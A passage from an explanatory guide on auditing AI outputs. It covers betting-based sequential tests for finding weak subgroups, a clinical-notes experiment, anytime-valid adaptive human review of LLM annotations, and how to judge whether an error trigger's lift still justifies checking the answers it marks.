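The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the system on each check. Suppose the standard is 83% accuracy and the auditor bets that the chosen group's accuracy is only 63%. An error multiplies the stake by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.18, and a correct output multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76.

If the group's true accuracy is 83%, these gains and losses cancel out on average, and if it is higher, the auditor tends to lose. So if the system has no weak spot, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the stake does reach 20, the auditor can stop and report a weak spot. This takes about 20 checks on average if the group's true accuracy is 58%.

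Zhou and colleagues also tested a more flexible version that adjusts the bet size as results come in and allows for a learning period before the auditor finds a weak group.

#### The clinical-notes experiment

The researchers tried the method on the clinical-notes tool described earlier. Each check compared the tool's output with a human annotation for one category in one of 81 notes. They set the standard at 83%, which 11 of the 28 categories failed to meet.

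An automated auditor began with 20 random checks and could make up to 400. It was not given the tool's accuracy in each category or any indication of which categories to suspect. After each check, it updated a prediction of where the tool was likely to be wrong, and it eventually concentrated on the less accurate categories. The flexible version of the test detected the weakness most often and with the fewest checks, except for an auditor given the poor categories in advance.

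#### What a pass doesn't show

In a simulation with science questions, Zhou and colleagues gave a system a weakness in chemistry. Auditors that followed a fixed plan often missed it, so the system frequently passed. Those results accurately reported what the audits found, but someone could easily mistake them for proof that the system was sound.

A pass supports that broader conclusion only if the auditor would find any sufficiently large weak spot given enough checks. Drawing cases at random and using the results to predict where errors occur can meet this condition, which is another reason to keep a random share. But the guarantee holds only as the number of checks grows without limit, and it doesn't cover groups below the minimum size. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid test can reliably declare a pass before the auditor has done all the agreed checks.

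#### Adaptive audits that still give a rate

An audit can adapt to its results and still estimate the overall rate if every item keeps a known chance of selection above zero. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to items that arrive one at a time. A program gives each new item a chance of human review, which is higher when the human's judgment is hard to predict but never below a fixed minimum. It then weights the results by those chances.

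The estimate comes with an interval that remains valid whenever reviewers stop. On a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 labels to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. Being able to stop at any time requires extra labels, though. A plain random sample whose size is fixed in advance needs only about 385 for a 95% interval of that width.

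### Keeping the triggers up to date

The random share of an audit can also reveal new triggers. In the running example, the 300 unmarked answers yield about six errors a month, all of which the existing trigger missed. Reviewers can keep a list of these errors, turn any shared cause into a candidate trigger, and test it as described earlier.

A failure mechanism that affects 1% of the unmarked answers has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a month's 300 checks. One that affects 0.1% has only a 26% chance in any month, but a 97% chance over a year. Reviewers should therefore keep a record of the errors found in earlier months, unless a model change has made them obsolete.

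Sampling both strata also measures the trigger's lift every month without extra work. Reviewers should start a new record whenever the model, its instructions or the search step changes. The GDPR and civil code tests showed that replacing one model with another can even reverse which group of questions has more errors. Proportional sampling is safer for the first month after a change, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

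A trigger is no longer worth using when its lift falls below the break-even point in the yield formula. Once set-up is complete, that point is the ratio of the checking times, which is 1.5 in the running example. Suppose the first audit after a switch to a new model finds 12 errors in 400 marked answers and 6 in 300 unmarked ones. The error rate among marked answers is 3% and the estimated base rate is 2.15%, so the lift is 1.4. Because this is below 1.5, a random spot-check would find slightly more errors per hour than checking marked answers.

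One month's result is weak evidence, since 12 errors in 400 answers are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 1.7% to 5.2%. Reviewers could reduce the trigger's share of review hours and drop it if the next month's lift is also below 1.5. The answers it would have marked then join the unmarked stratum, where the random sample can still find errors if the old mechanism returns.
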